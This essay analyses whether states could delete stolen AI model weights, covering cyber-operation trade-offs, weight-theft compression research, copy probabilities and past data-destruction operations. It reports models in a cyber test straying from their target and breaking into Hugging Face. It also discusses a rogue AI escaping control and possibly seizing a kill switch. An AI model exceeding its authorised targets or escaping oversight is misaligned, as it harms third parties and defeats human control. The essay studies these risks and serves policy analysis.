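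The other four Ukrainian cases fit this pattern fairly well. In 2015, after 19 months of work, hackers cut power to 230,000 people, but staff switched to manual control and restored it within six hours. A more ambitious attack on Kyiv's grid took 31 months of work, and the power was back in 75 minutes, partly because the hackers had entered network addresses in the wrong order. NotPetya, which took only six months of work, spread by itself and destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached 65 countries, including Russia. For their next operation, BadRabbit, the hackers used much the same code but spread it by hand. They kept control this time, but they needed 12 months and hit only about 200 targets.

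If a president orders every copy of a stolen model deleted within a week, the operators need speed to meet the deadline, intensity to destroy every copy permanently, and control to avoid wiping a hospital or a military system by mistake. If they give up intensity, they can erase the copy on a server they already understand and leave the rest. If they give up control, they can release software that spreads by itself and wipes whatever resembles the weights, but NotPetya shows the danger of doing so. If they give up speed, they can map the thief's storage properly, but the model may be obsolete by the time they finish.

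In a later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Reaching a stolen model that could help somebody build a weapon within weeks would be a very important and urgent goal.

Jason Healey, the critic of persistent engagement, objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what such operations achieve ignores several key factors. The evidence is also limited to five operations against one country, four of them attributed to the same Russian group. All five became public, and a secret operation that worked perfectly would probably never enter a study like this. Maschmeyer chose Ukraine partly because conditions there favoured the hackers, who had spies in Ukrainian institutions and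 knew the Russian technology in many plants. Their failures despite these advantages are stronger evidence for the theory, but any successful operations that stayed secret would still be missing from the record.

He judges an operation by whether it advanced a state's political goals or shifted the balance of power. That is a stricter test than a deletion needs to meet, because a deletion might be worthwhile if it held back one laboratory for three months. He also says cyber operations are more likely to be useful in the rivalry between the United States and China, because military force between nuclear powers is so dangerous.

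The trilemma measures time from the start of an operation, so a state that did the slow work in advance can still act quickly when it needs to. This is probably the best argument for gaining access to networks before any theft. Early access helps only if the weights turn up in a network the operators have already studied.

### If the thief defends itself well

RAND's 2024 study on protecting weights grades AI developers on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker they could keep out. RAND meant the levels for companies guarding their own models, but they can also be applied to a thief guarding a stolen copy against the victim state. The budgets and team sizes in the table come from Dean's summary, and the last column assumes that an attacker one level up can get in.

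| Thief's level | Attack that the thief can withstand | What the victim state would need |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks | About ten experienced people with up to $1 million and several months |
| SL3 | A major criminal group or an insider with up to $1 million | A standard state operation, with about 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
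| SL4 | A standard state operation | A top-priority state operation, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |
| SL5 | A top-priority state operation | More than any attacker in RAND's scale has |

The victim could still hack a thief secured at SL3, since states carry out over 100 operations of the required size every year. At SL4, the victim would have to make the operation a national priority for several years, which few stolen models would justify. At SL5, it should expect to fail. Dean's version of SL5 means a 95% chance of stopping the best state hackers from stealing the weights within two months.

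The levels don't apply perfectly to deletion because RAND designed them around theft. A thief has to get terabytes of weights out of the building, and Dean considers limiting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching level 3. That limit does little against deletion, because the operators only have to send a small command in and don't need to take the file out. Deletion is harder than theft in another respect, because the operators have to reach every copy, while a thief needs only one.

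Dean guessed in 2025 that the leading Chinese company would raise the protection of its weights from about level 1 at the end of 2025 to above level 3 by the end of 2026, partly from fear of American sabotage. Nobody outside China can easily check this forecast, but the motive is plausible, and it would be stronger for a laboratory that had just stolen a model and expected retaliation.

Reaching SL5 would probably take longer. In a November 2024 workshop poll, 15 of 27 respondents disagreed that a government could bring an entire frontier AI project to that level within six months, even if it made this its top defence priority and had over $100 billion to spend. Six agreed and six were neutral. Protecting a single spare copy is much easier, because the thief can disconnect it from any network.

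### What an air gap blocks

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. It stops operators from logging in remotely, and if they get software across the gap, they can't send it new instructions or receive reports from it.

Engineers still have to bring software updates, replacement drives and new data into an air-gapped system, and suppliers deliver its hardware. Any of these can carry malicious software, as happened with Stuxnet. The thief also takes the weights over a network before moving them to the isolated machines. Until that move, they sit on connected computers, perhaps for only a few hours, where operators who already have access could reach them. A badly run air gap may also have a forgotten maintenance connection that leaves the system reachable over a network.

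Software that crosses the air gap has to run without further instructions, so its designers must decide in advance how it will recognise the weights, when it will erase them and what it will leave untouched. If the thief has since reorganised its storage, nobody can correct the software. In Maschmeyer's terms, the operators have lost much of their control. They also can't check from inside the network whether the operation worked, so they would have to rely on an informant or on signs that the laboratory's work had stopped.

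An air gap hinders tracking even more than deletion. Deletion software could in principle work without contacting its makers, but information about who uses the weights is useless until someone carries it out of the isolated network.

For an isolated archive, a human agent might therefore be better than a hacker. Maschmeyer observes that spies can use some force, such as blackmail or breaking down a door, while hackers whose method fails can't force a computer to obey. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book on subversion argues that cyber operations are often less effective than these older methods. But recruiting someone inside a foreign weapons institute is slow and dangerous, and it would also have to begin before the theft.

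Air-gapping a stolen model makes it harder for the thief to use, because engineers have to work on site and updates arrive slowly. A state laboratory with a few dozen users may accept these limits, but a company that wants to sell a chatbot can't air-gap the computers that serve its customers. It can still keep a spare copy of the weights offline, where no remote operation would reach it.

### A fictional retaliation and a forecast

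*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about the race to superhuman AI, includes a retaliation of this kind. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American model, in under two hours in February 2027. The developer spots the transfer and tells the White House. The president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, an invented name for China's leading AI company.

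The attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage". By then China has put 40% of its AI computing power into a development zone at a nuclear power station, where it has closed the external connections and divided the work into compartments. DeepCent carries on, hurrying to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

This thought experiment is useful because it removes several of the victim's usual problems. The Americans know about the theft at once, know who did it, and have a president willing to act. They still fail because China had prepared for retaliation by starting to build the zone in mid-2026, months before it took the weights.

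The scenario puts 40% of China's computing power inside the zone but doesn't explain why attacks on the other 60% achieve so little. Nor does it describe where DeepCent keeps its copies of Agent-2. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, but the failure of the attacks is ultimately a judgment. The attacks are also meant to sabotage the company in general, so even within the story they don't test whether the stolen weights could be deleted.

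Dean's forecast, which accompanies the scenario, gives a separate 40% figure for how much American sabotage slows Chinese AI research. He estimates the slowdown at under 1% in December 2025, 2% in December 2026, 10% in August 2027 and 40% in December 2027. He assumes that by then American AI will be so far ahead at hacking that even an isolated Chinese project can't keep it out.

The last figure relies on the same session of about ten people in January 2025, who considered a cyberwar in which each side sabotages the other's AI development. An AI's "hacking horizon" is the length of hacking task it completes half the time, measured in working time for a top team of five. The participants estimated that if China's AI had a horizon of one day, the American horizon would have to be about 23 days for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. Dean takes this to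 mean that a slowdown of about a third requires an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times. He forecasts that the American advantage will reach 50 times in December 2027.

None of this is evidence about deletion. The participants were judging how much research time one side could cost the other, and poisoned data or a hidden bug in a training run could do that while leaving every copy of the weights intact. Dean's own numbers show the difference. In December 2027 his Chinese company still does research 200 times as fast as it would without AI, after the slowdown. Without the sabotage, the figure would be:

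200 ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 333 times as fast

A company in that position has lost a lot of time but still has very powerful models. The forecast also depends on the opinions of about ten people, given nearly three years before the date it covers, about a conflict nobody has seen.

### What AI adds, and to whom

A shortage of skilled people has long limited cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists it among the reasons such operations have seldom had broad strategic effects, along with complex classification rules and the difficulty of predicting what an operation will do. AI is already easing the shortage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

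The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

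AISI also runs simulated networks called cyber ranges, which are closer to a real operation because a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the second range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are better read as a minimum.

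A state could also spend far more on each attempt than AISI did. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released up to February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied a model's computing budget by a given factor, the model progressed further by roughly the same amount, and they saw no plateau.

The ranges cover only the middle of an operation against stolen weights. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to find the right laboratory or break in. AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that fails four times in ten can try again on a range, but in a thief's network one failure that sets off an alarm may lead the engineers to disconnect everything.

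In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had strayed from their intended target and used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that AI agents can get into a live company's systems, though an AI-hosting site on the open internet is easier to reach than an isolated laboratory. Agents that could work unsupervised against well-defended networks for weeks or months would be a larger step. They might have become feasible around 2028 to 2030 if doubling times of seven or eight months had continued. AISI's newer estimate suggests an earlier date, provided that progress on test tasks carries over to defended networks.

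For a deletion order, AI would mostly help with speed. It can study unfamiliar software and find flaws in days rather than the months people would need, which weakens the argument that operators must always have access before the theft. It helps less with control, because even skilled operators still can't detect a copy that never appears on the network, such as one on a drive in a drawer.

The thief can also use AI to defend its copy. During a two-week effort, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their research platform for security mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. A laboratory that expected retaliation could do the same. It wouldn't need the stolen model, since openly published models trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI warns that open models may not match the latest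 jump in closed models' capabilities.

A thief that does have the stolen model starts with roughly the same hacking and defensive skill as the victim. The victim regains an advantage only as it builds better models. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of six and a half months is worth a factor of:

2^(6.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.6

Respondents to Dean's poll thought sabotage needed a factor of about 23, which would take a lead of about 21 months at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because AISI and Dean define their horizons differently and the poll was tiny, but it suggests that an ordinary lead in AI wouldn't be enough to overwhelm a thief that used its own models competently.

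It is unclear whether AI helps defence as much as attack in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI tools built for defence may also speed up attacks and shift the balance in "sometimes unpredictable ways". Dean tentatively expects that through 2028 both sides will be approaching a limit that favours defence. In his forecast, AI agents guarding each side's systems constantly devise new defences and repair flaws. A thief benefits from these repairs only if its engineers install them, and large organisations are often slow to do so. A victim state would have its best chance in the first days after the theft, before the thief has used the model to check its own network, but it could act then only if it already had access to that network.

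## Why easy copying defeats deletion

Suppose the operators reach the thief's network and erase the weights they find there. They have destroyed some copies of a computer file, and the usual objection to deletion is that there will be others. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Copying the weights is quick and cheap, so the thief will probably make many copies.
2. One complete copy is enough to recreate all the others.
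3. The victim state can't list every copy.
4. The victim will therefore probably miss one, and even if it misses none, it can't know that it has succeeded.

An operation might destroy every copy and still leave the victim unable to confirm it. Barnett (2026) treats confirmation as the main problem in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He argues that once a dangerous model exists and other states know about it, its owner might be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is. That owner at least wants to be believed, whereas a thief has a strong reason to hide a copy, so the victim state's job is harder than a treaty inspector's.

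### What a copy costs

A model with 2.5 trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 5 terabytes. Inside a data centre, a fast link between machines might carry 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, one copy takes:

5 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes

Slow disks or a busy network could stretch this to an hour or more, which is still a short time. New copies can also be copied in turn. If every machine that has the weights passes them to one more machine in each round, the number of copies doubles every 400 seconds, and one copy becomes 32 after five rounds, or about 33 minutes.

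Copies are also cheap to store, since a drive that can hold the file costs a few hundred dollars at most. Running a copy takes more equipment than storing one, but far less than training the model did. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run.

Because weights are easy to copy, a thief can have as many copies as it wants, and can make another within minutes of suspecting an intruder. Not every thief will make many, however, and one that fears discovery might deliberately keep only two.

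### How small a usable copy can be

A surviving copy doesn't have to be perfect. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far a thief could shrink a model before smuggling it out of a data centre. Engineers normally compress a model to make it run faster, and they rarely shrink it below a quarter of its original size because the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can compress it much further, because a badly damaged copy can be repaired later with more training.

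The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and sorted similar groups into clusters. The compressed file stores only a cluster number for each group and a codebook with one typical example per cluster. They repeated the process up to four times on the errors that remained. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebook, then trained the model further on ordinary text.

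Brown and colleagues tested this compression and retraining on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, normally stored at 16 bits each. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the restored model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model that started with random parameters and had the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the retraining alone can't explain the result. At 0.58 bits, the restored model's score fell to 48.4%. Brown and colleagues call the 1.15-bit version sixteenfold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is nearer 14.

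Their example of a large model has 1.8 trillion parameters and fills 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each. At 1.15 bits it would need:

1.8 trillion × 1.15 bits ÷ 8 = 259 billion bytes, or about 259 gigabytes

That would fit on some phones. But nobody has shown that a frontier model still works well after this much compression. A model with seven billion parameters had larger losses, with its MMLU score dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The researchers gave that model only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain some of the difference. The paper's most dramatic figure, 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, is based only on how closely the compressed numbers match the original ones. Nobody restored that model and tested how well it worked.

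An operation that erases all the full-size files could therefore fail because of one compressed backup, provided that the thief can afford the retraining. For Qwen2-1.5B this took 1 billion tokens of text, compared with the 7 trillion used to train the original:

1 billion ÷ 7 trillion ≈ 0.014%

If the same proportion held for a model that cost $200 million to train, the repair would cost about $28,000. Repairing a large model might cost a hundred times that, which a state laboratory could still easily afford.

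A single surviving copy is usually enough to defeat deletion, provided it is complete and the thief can read it and has the chips to run it. Developers split large models into many files, and a backup missing a tenth of them isn't a working model.

### Where the copies are

Stolen weights leave copies behind as they move. They may first arrive at a staging server, a rented or hacked machine where the thief collects the pieces. From there they go to the laboratory's main storage, which probably keeps duplicates automatically in case a disk fails. Every cluster that runs the model keeps its own copy, because fetching terabytes from central storage each time would be slow. The backup system makes more copies. Someone may also lock away a copy on a portable drive or tape, and the laboratory may share the model with a ministry, a military institute or a friendly company.

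A hypothetical laboratory might have 20 copies of the weights without anyone trying to make deletion difficult: one on the staging server, three in main storage, eight on serving clusters, four in backups, two on offline drives and two with partners.

Further training creates more copies. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. Barnett observes that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model. Late checkpoints differ slightly from the final version and are nearly as capable.

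An intruder with good access could find many of these copies. Backup software keeps a catalogue, and file systems record what administrators have moved. But these records cover only the copies that the laboratory tracks. An engineer who saved the weights to a spare server for an experiment may have told nobody, in which case even the thief has no complete list. If a courier carried a drive to another institute, the logs may show only that someone connected a drive, and when.

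The claim that a victim can't list every copy is strong when the thief is a large laboratory and much weaker when it is a small gang with two rented servers. It might be false for a gang whose members discuss everything they do in a chat the victim can read.

### The odds of erasing them all

In the simplest calculation, the operators have the same chance p of erasing each copy, and success with one copy tells them nothing about the others. The chance of erasing all n copies is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. With a 90% chance for each copy and 20 copies:

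0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

With 50 copies it is about 0.5%. The table shows how quickly the odds fall.

| Chance of erasing each copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | about 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

To have a 90% chance of erasing all 20, the operators would need about a 99.5% chance with each one.

This calculation is too pessimistic about copies on the same network. One administrator's account may control every serving cluster and the main storage, so a single compromise could reach all of them together. It is better to give the online copies one shared probability, q. Each of the m offline copies then has its own probability, r, and the chance of complete success is q × rᵐ. If q is 0.8, r is 0.2 and there are two offline copies:

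0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, or about 3%

The number of online copies no longer appears in the formula. If one account controls them all, a thief gains little protection by having 50 instead of five. Offline copies reduce the operation's chance of success much more, from 80% with none to 16% with one and 3% with two.

Real laboratories would fall between these two simple cases. If a separate account controls the backups, they need their own factor in the formula. If both offline drives are in the same safe, an informant who reaches one probably reaches the other, and the chance rises back to about 16%. Wiping the clusters will alarm the thief, who may then move the drives, so operators who want the offline copies would have to reach them first or at the same time.

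All of these figures assume that the victim knows about every copy. If there is a 70% chance that its list is complete, the 16% becomes:

0.7 × 0.16 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

The operators can't fix this by working harder on the copies they know about, and it also makes success difficult to confirm afterwards. Suppose an operation had a 16% chance of erasing everything, and the victim then watches for three months and sees no sign of the model. If a copy had survived, there might have been an even chance of seeing no sign anyway, because the thief would be more careful after an attack. The chance that the model is really gone is now:

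0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28, or 28%

In this example, which uses invented inputs, three months without any sign of the stolen model raise the victim's confidence that the deletion worked from 16% to 28%. The evidence would be weak under most plausible assumptions, because an outside observer can't distinguish a deleted model from one locked in a safe.

### Software that hunts for copies

People can't search every computer in the world, so one option to consider is software that spreads and searches on its own. Vermeer (2025) examined this idea for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, but for a different emergency, in which an AI system outside human control has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He compared three responses that the United States could attempt alone and at short notice: nuclear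 explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools sent out against the rogue system.

One such tool, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would enter the systems where the rogue AI had spread and remove it. It would have to break into those systems, keep its access and defeat an opponent that adapts, all while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that control and effectiveness may be incompatible, because a tool with strict limits might lose to an opponent with none. But a government could give its tool whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

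The other tool, "digital vermin", would copy itself from system to system and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, without removing anything. Ideally it would include a kill switch so that people could stop it after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. He notes that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and that the AI might recover from backups even after the nuclear explosions. He concludes that the lack of good responses makes prevention more important.

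Hunting a stolen file would be easier than hunting a rogue AI in one respect, because the file can't resist, though the thief's engineers may. It would be harder in another, because stolen weights can sit on a disconnected disk for years. A rogue AI has to run to do anything, so it occupies chips and sends traffic that a hunting program could detect. Hunting software would work best against copies in active use, which human operators also have the best chance of finding.

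Vermeer was also considering a threat so extreme that a government might accept enormous collateral damage to stop it. Releasing self-spreading software onto other people's computers would be very hard to defend as a response to one laboratory stealing one model.

### Models made from the stolen one

The thief may also have used the stolen weights to make derivative models. Most of these work without the original weights once they are finished, so erasing the original does not affect them.

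A derivative's resemblance to the original depends on how the thief made it. Further training changes many of the weights slightly. Compression rounds or regroups them, and merging averages them with the weights of another model that has the same structure. A search for exact matches fails in all three cases, because investigators commonly identify a file by its hash, a short digest of the contents, and changing a single weight produces a different hash. Operators might still recognise the file by its size or structure. A distilled model is much harder to recognise because its weights are newly trained.

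One exception is the adapter, a small file of adjustments in which engineers often save the results of further training. It works only with the original weights, so erasing every copy of them would make it useless. The thief can avoid this by merging the adjustments into a full copy of the weights, which is routine.

Distillation also leaves behind the text that the original model produced. Lawfare reports Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June. If an exchange averaged 5,000 characters, at one byte each, the whole collection would take up:

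28.8 million × 5,000 bytes = 144 billion bytes, or 144 gigabytes

A thief who held the weights could use the model to generate an archive of text, then train a series of new models on it even after losing the stolen one. The archive would look like any other training data to an intruder.

Deletion might still leave the thief with a weaker model, because distilled models are usually worse than their teachers. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. There may be exceptions on particular tasks. Moonshot AI admits that its Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall, but according to CBS News it also claims that K3 beats Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Outsiders can't tell how much of K3's performance comes from the data that Moonshot allegedly took from Fable 5, so this is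 only weak evidence of what a distilled model can do.

A thief can compress a stolen model within hours or days, but distilling a strong new one from it probably takes weeks or months. Deleting the weights in the first week would therefore harm the thief much more than deleting them half a year later.

### The early window

Deletion is most likely to work while the only stolen copy is on a staging server, before the thief has made backups or derivatives. The victim may then need to erase just one machine.

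How long this lasts depends largely on how fast the thief dares to move the data. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides the weights in a public AI service's ordinary traffic to customers. For a service that sends text and images, their assumptions let the thief move about 245 billion bits a day. The 3.6-terabyte model is 28.8 trillion bits, so:

28.8 trillion ÷ 245 billion ≈ 118 days

With 32-fold compression, which they consider extreme, the theft takes about 3.7 days instead of 118. They also assume a 0.1% chance each day that the developer notices, so the total chance of detection falls from about 11% to 0.4%. Better compression therefore gives the developer less time to notice the theft and stop it.

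Until the transfer finishes, the staging server holds only part of the model. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than the whole, so wiping the server on the last day could still defeat the theft. But the thief can prevent this by forwarding each piece as it arrives. Once a complete copy is on the laboratory's fast network, making another takes about seven minutes.

Few governments would learn of the theft in time. Dean's forecasters gave the US government only about an even chance of finding out within a month. If they were right, the window for deletion would often close before the government knew about the theft. Wasil and colleagues remark that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, when detection is also less useful. Because weights cannot be "unreleased", they recommend prevention, including intelligence work that could reveal a plan to steal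 a model in advance. The same intelligence would help with an early deletion, since operators could already be watching the staging server.

### Thieves with few copies or no key

A secretive thief, such as a weapons institute, might keep just two copies, one on an isolated machine and another in a safe. Deletion would still probably fail, because if the operators have an independent 20% chance of deleting each copy, they have only a 4% chance of deleting both. A single copy would be easier to delete, but the thief would then risk losing a very valuable model to an ordinary disk failure.

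Encryption offers the victim a much better prospect. If the thief copied the weights in encrypted form and never got the key, it has terabytes of unreadable data, and making more copies doesn't help. The developer can re-encrypt its own weights under a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. If the encryption is sound and the thief never finds the old key, this ruins all the stolen copies at once, including any stored offline where hackers can't reach them, without anyone having to enter the thief's network.

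The developer would have to act quickly, because a key is typically only 32 bytes long and an insider could write it on paper. The method also fails if the thief took the weights from a machine that was running the model, since ordinary chips can compute only with unencrypted weights. The thief in Brown and colleagues' study has this kind of access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a purpose-built device that would protect the weights in hardware. The device would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip, so engineers might find it easier to prove mathematically that its design is secure. If such devices worked, they would deal with stolen copies better than any deletion operation, but developers would have to install them before the theft.

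### What a delay is worth

If complete deletion is unlikely, a victim state might settle for delaying the thief. The value of a delay falls quickly as the stolen model ages.

Take a Chinese laboratory that steals a newly released American model and would have matched it alone in six and a half months, the gap that 80,000 Hours estimates. On the day of the theft the stolen model is 6.5 months ahead of the laboratory's own best. A month later it is 5.5 months ahead, and eventually the advantage disappears. Plotted over time, the advantage forms a triangle, whose area gives a rough measure of the total benefit:

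½ × 6.5 × 6.5 ≈ 21

Suppose an operation deprives the laboratory of the model for one month, starting a month after the theft. The average advantage during that month is 5, so the laboratory loses 5 ÷ 21, or about 24%, of the benefit. If the same interruption starts five months after the theft, the laboratory loses only about 5%. Even complete and permanent deletion at three months removes just 29% of the benefit, and the fastest Ukrainian operation that Maschmeyer studied took three months.

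The real loss could be smaller, because a laboratory that used the stolen model to speed up its own research would keep those gains after the deletion. A model stolen two months before its release would start 8.5 months ahead, which raises the total benefit by about 70%, so an operation would have more to remove.

A partial deletion might not cost the thief even a month. Reading 5 terabytes back from an offline drive at 200 megabytes per second takes:

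5 trillion ÷ 200 million = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

Most of the delay would come from finding the intruder, rebuilding the servers and deciding whether they were safe to use. Any serious disruption of the laboratory's computing cluster would cause much the same delay, whether or not it touched the weights. A state that only wants to slow a rival therefore has little reason to target the stolen file, although disrupting the whole cluster would harm more of the laboratory's work and be harder to present as taking back stolen property.

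The thief can also try to steal the model again, because the developer still has its own copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Unless the developer has closed the route used in the first theft, deletion may delay the thief only for as long as a second theft takes.

If the fear is that somebody will use the stolen model to build a weapon, a delay of a few weeks could help investigators find the people involved or help a health agency prepare. But even a perfect deletion would keep the capability out of reach only for a limited time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, somebody with ten chips could train an equally capable one about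 6.3 years from now at the slow rate, or 1.7 years from now at the fast rate. That person may not have to wait so long, because a company could publish the weights of an equally capable model within months.

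## What past operations to destroy data achieved

States have broken into foreign computers to destroy data, but no publicly known operation has targeted a stolen AI model. In the closest case, Australia's electronic intelligence agency attacked a Russian company that was storing stolen medical records. Other operations have wiped propaganda and, reportedly, industrial files. In some well-documented cases, somebody destroyed nearly every copy of some data, but the remaining copy was enough to restore it.

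### Australia and the stolen Medibank records

In October 2022 hackers stole the records of about 9.7 million customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. They demanded $9.7 million, a dollar per customer, but Medibank refused to pay. According to TRT World's *Hackers declare 'case closed' as they leak more Australian health data*, the hackers began posting records on a dark-web forum on 9 November. About three weeks later they posted what they said was the rest, though Medibank called that batch incomplete and hard to understand.

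The stolen Medibank data was on servers owned by ZServers, a Russian company that sold "bulletproof" hosting, meaning it rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints and police requests. ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* (2025) gives the size of the data as 502 gigabytes, a little over a third the size of Kimi K3's weights. In the Australian Government's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025), ministers accuse ZServers of helping the thieves release the data as well as store it.

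The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) traced the data to ZServers and hacked the company. In the foreword to ASD's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), the defence minister, Richard Marles, writes that the operation disrupted the infrastructure that criminals used to store personal information stolen from millions of people around the world.

The public description of the method is brief. ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, told Powell, in *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*, that it was one of the agency's longest and most complex offensive operations. ASD and its allies collected intelligence from the network, then disrupted the servers. ITPro, citing Australia's Nine News, reports that ASD cut the company off from its own machines and cloud accounts. The title of a Risky Business podcast episode, *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk*, refers to a newspaper story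 that ZServers' staff went out drinking and came back to find that Australia had struck. If the story is right, the operators chose a time when nobody could interrupt them, as a team erasing several copies of a model would also want to do.

ITPro reports that Dutch police physically seized 127 ZServers machines in Amsterdam in February 2025. It also reports Bradshaw's statement that ASD had deleted roughly 250 terabytes of stolen information from several bulletproof hosts in a year. Neither figure is the number of servers ASD wiped. About 180 copies of Kimi K3 would fit in 250 terabytes, but the amount deleted doesn't show how much the criminals still have elsewhere.

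The operation came too late to keep the Medibank records private. Bradshaw became head of ASD in 2024 and said the operation happened in the first half of the year in which she spoke, so it came more than a year after the hackers posted the records. (Powell's article seems to mistake ZServers for a mainframe computer, so its details may be unreliable.) ASD also didn't remove everything ZServers was hosting, since the Dutch police still found ransomware and other malicious software on the machines they seized.

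The operation did help the government to identify the people behind the company. Marles writes that it enabled the sanctions Australia imposed on ZServers and five of its employees on 12 February 2025. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions too. The operation may also have stopped other criminals from using data that they hadn't yet published. A late operation against stolen weights could achieve more than this one did if the thief, unlike the Medibank hackers, had kept them private and the operators could find every copy.

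ASD doesn't claim that such operations stop its targets permanently. According to iTnews' *ASD takes cyber offensive to "tens" of targets in the last year*, Bradshaw's predecessor, Rachel Noble, told a parliamentary committee that the agency had taken 30 to 50 offensive actions in a year and that the hackers often found ways to regroup.

### Islamic State's media network

Operation Glowing Symphony, which US Cyber Command carried out in late 2016, had a much larger target. Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, was publishing videos, magazines and news bulletins in many languages. Cyber Command wanted to stop the group from using the internet to recruit and spread propaganda.

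According to NPR's 2019 interviews with people who took part, the group managed its worldwide distribution through only ten core accounts and servers. American operators got in, partly by tricking a member with an email, and spent months mapping the network. On the day of the operation, they locked administrators out of their accounts and deleted files. The group was a favourable target because a few accounts and servers controlled a very large output.

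Most of the public evidence comes from Cyber Command's own papers, which the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, obtained through freedom of information requests. The Archive published a first set with *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) and a second in January 2020. The second set included an assessment of the operation after 120 days, according to the Archive's announcement, copied by History News Network (2020).

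In these papers Cyber Command claims limited success. SecurityWeek quotes its statement that it "successfully contested ISIS in the information domain" by "imposing time and resource costs", meaning that the group had to put effort into repairs that could have gone into propaganda. Cyber Command also reported a significant reduction in the group's online campaign. Research at George Washington University's Program on Extremism found a large fall in the group's online activity, and the National Security Archive bases its partial and preliminary judgment that the operation worked on that finding. But Islamic State was losing Mosul and much of its other territory in the same months, so hacking can't explain the whole decline.

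In June 2017 the New York Times reported that the operation had at first looked successful because battlefield videos disappeared, but that American officials later found the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers. NPR's interviewees were more positive, saying that most of the media operation's servers were still down after six months. Both accounts could be true, because supporters can upload an old video again within minutes, but rebuilding an organisation that makes and distributes new ones takes longer.

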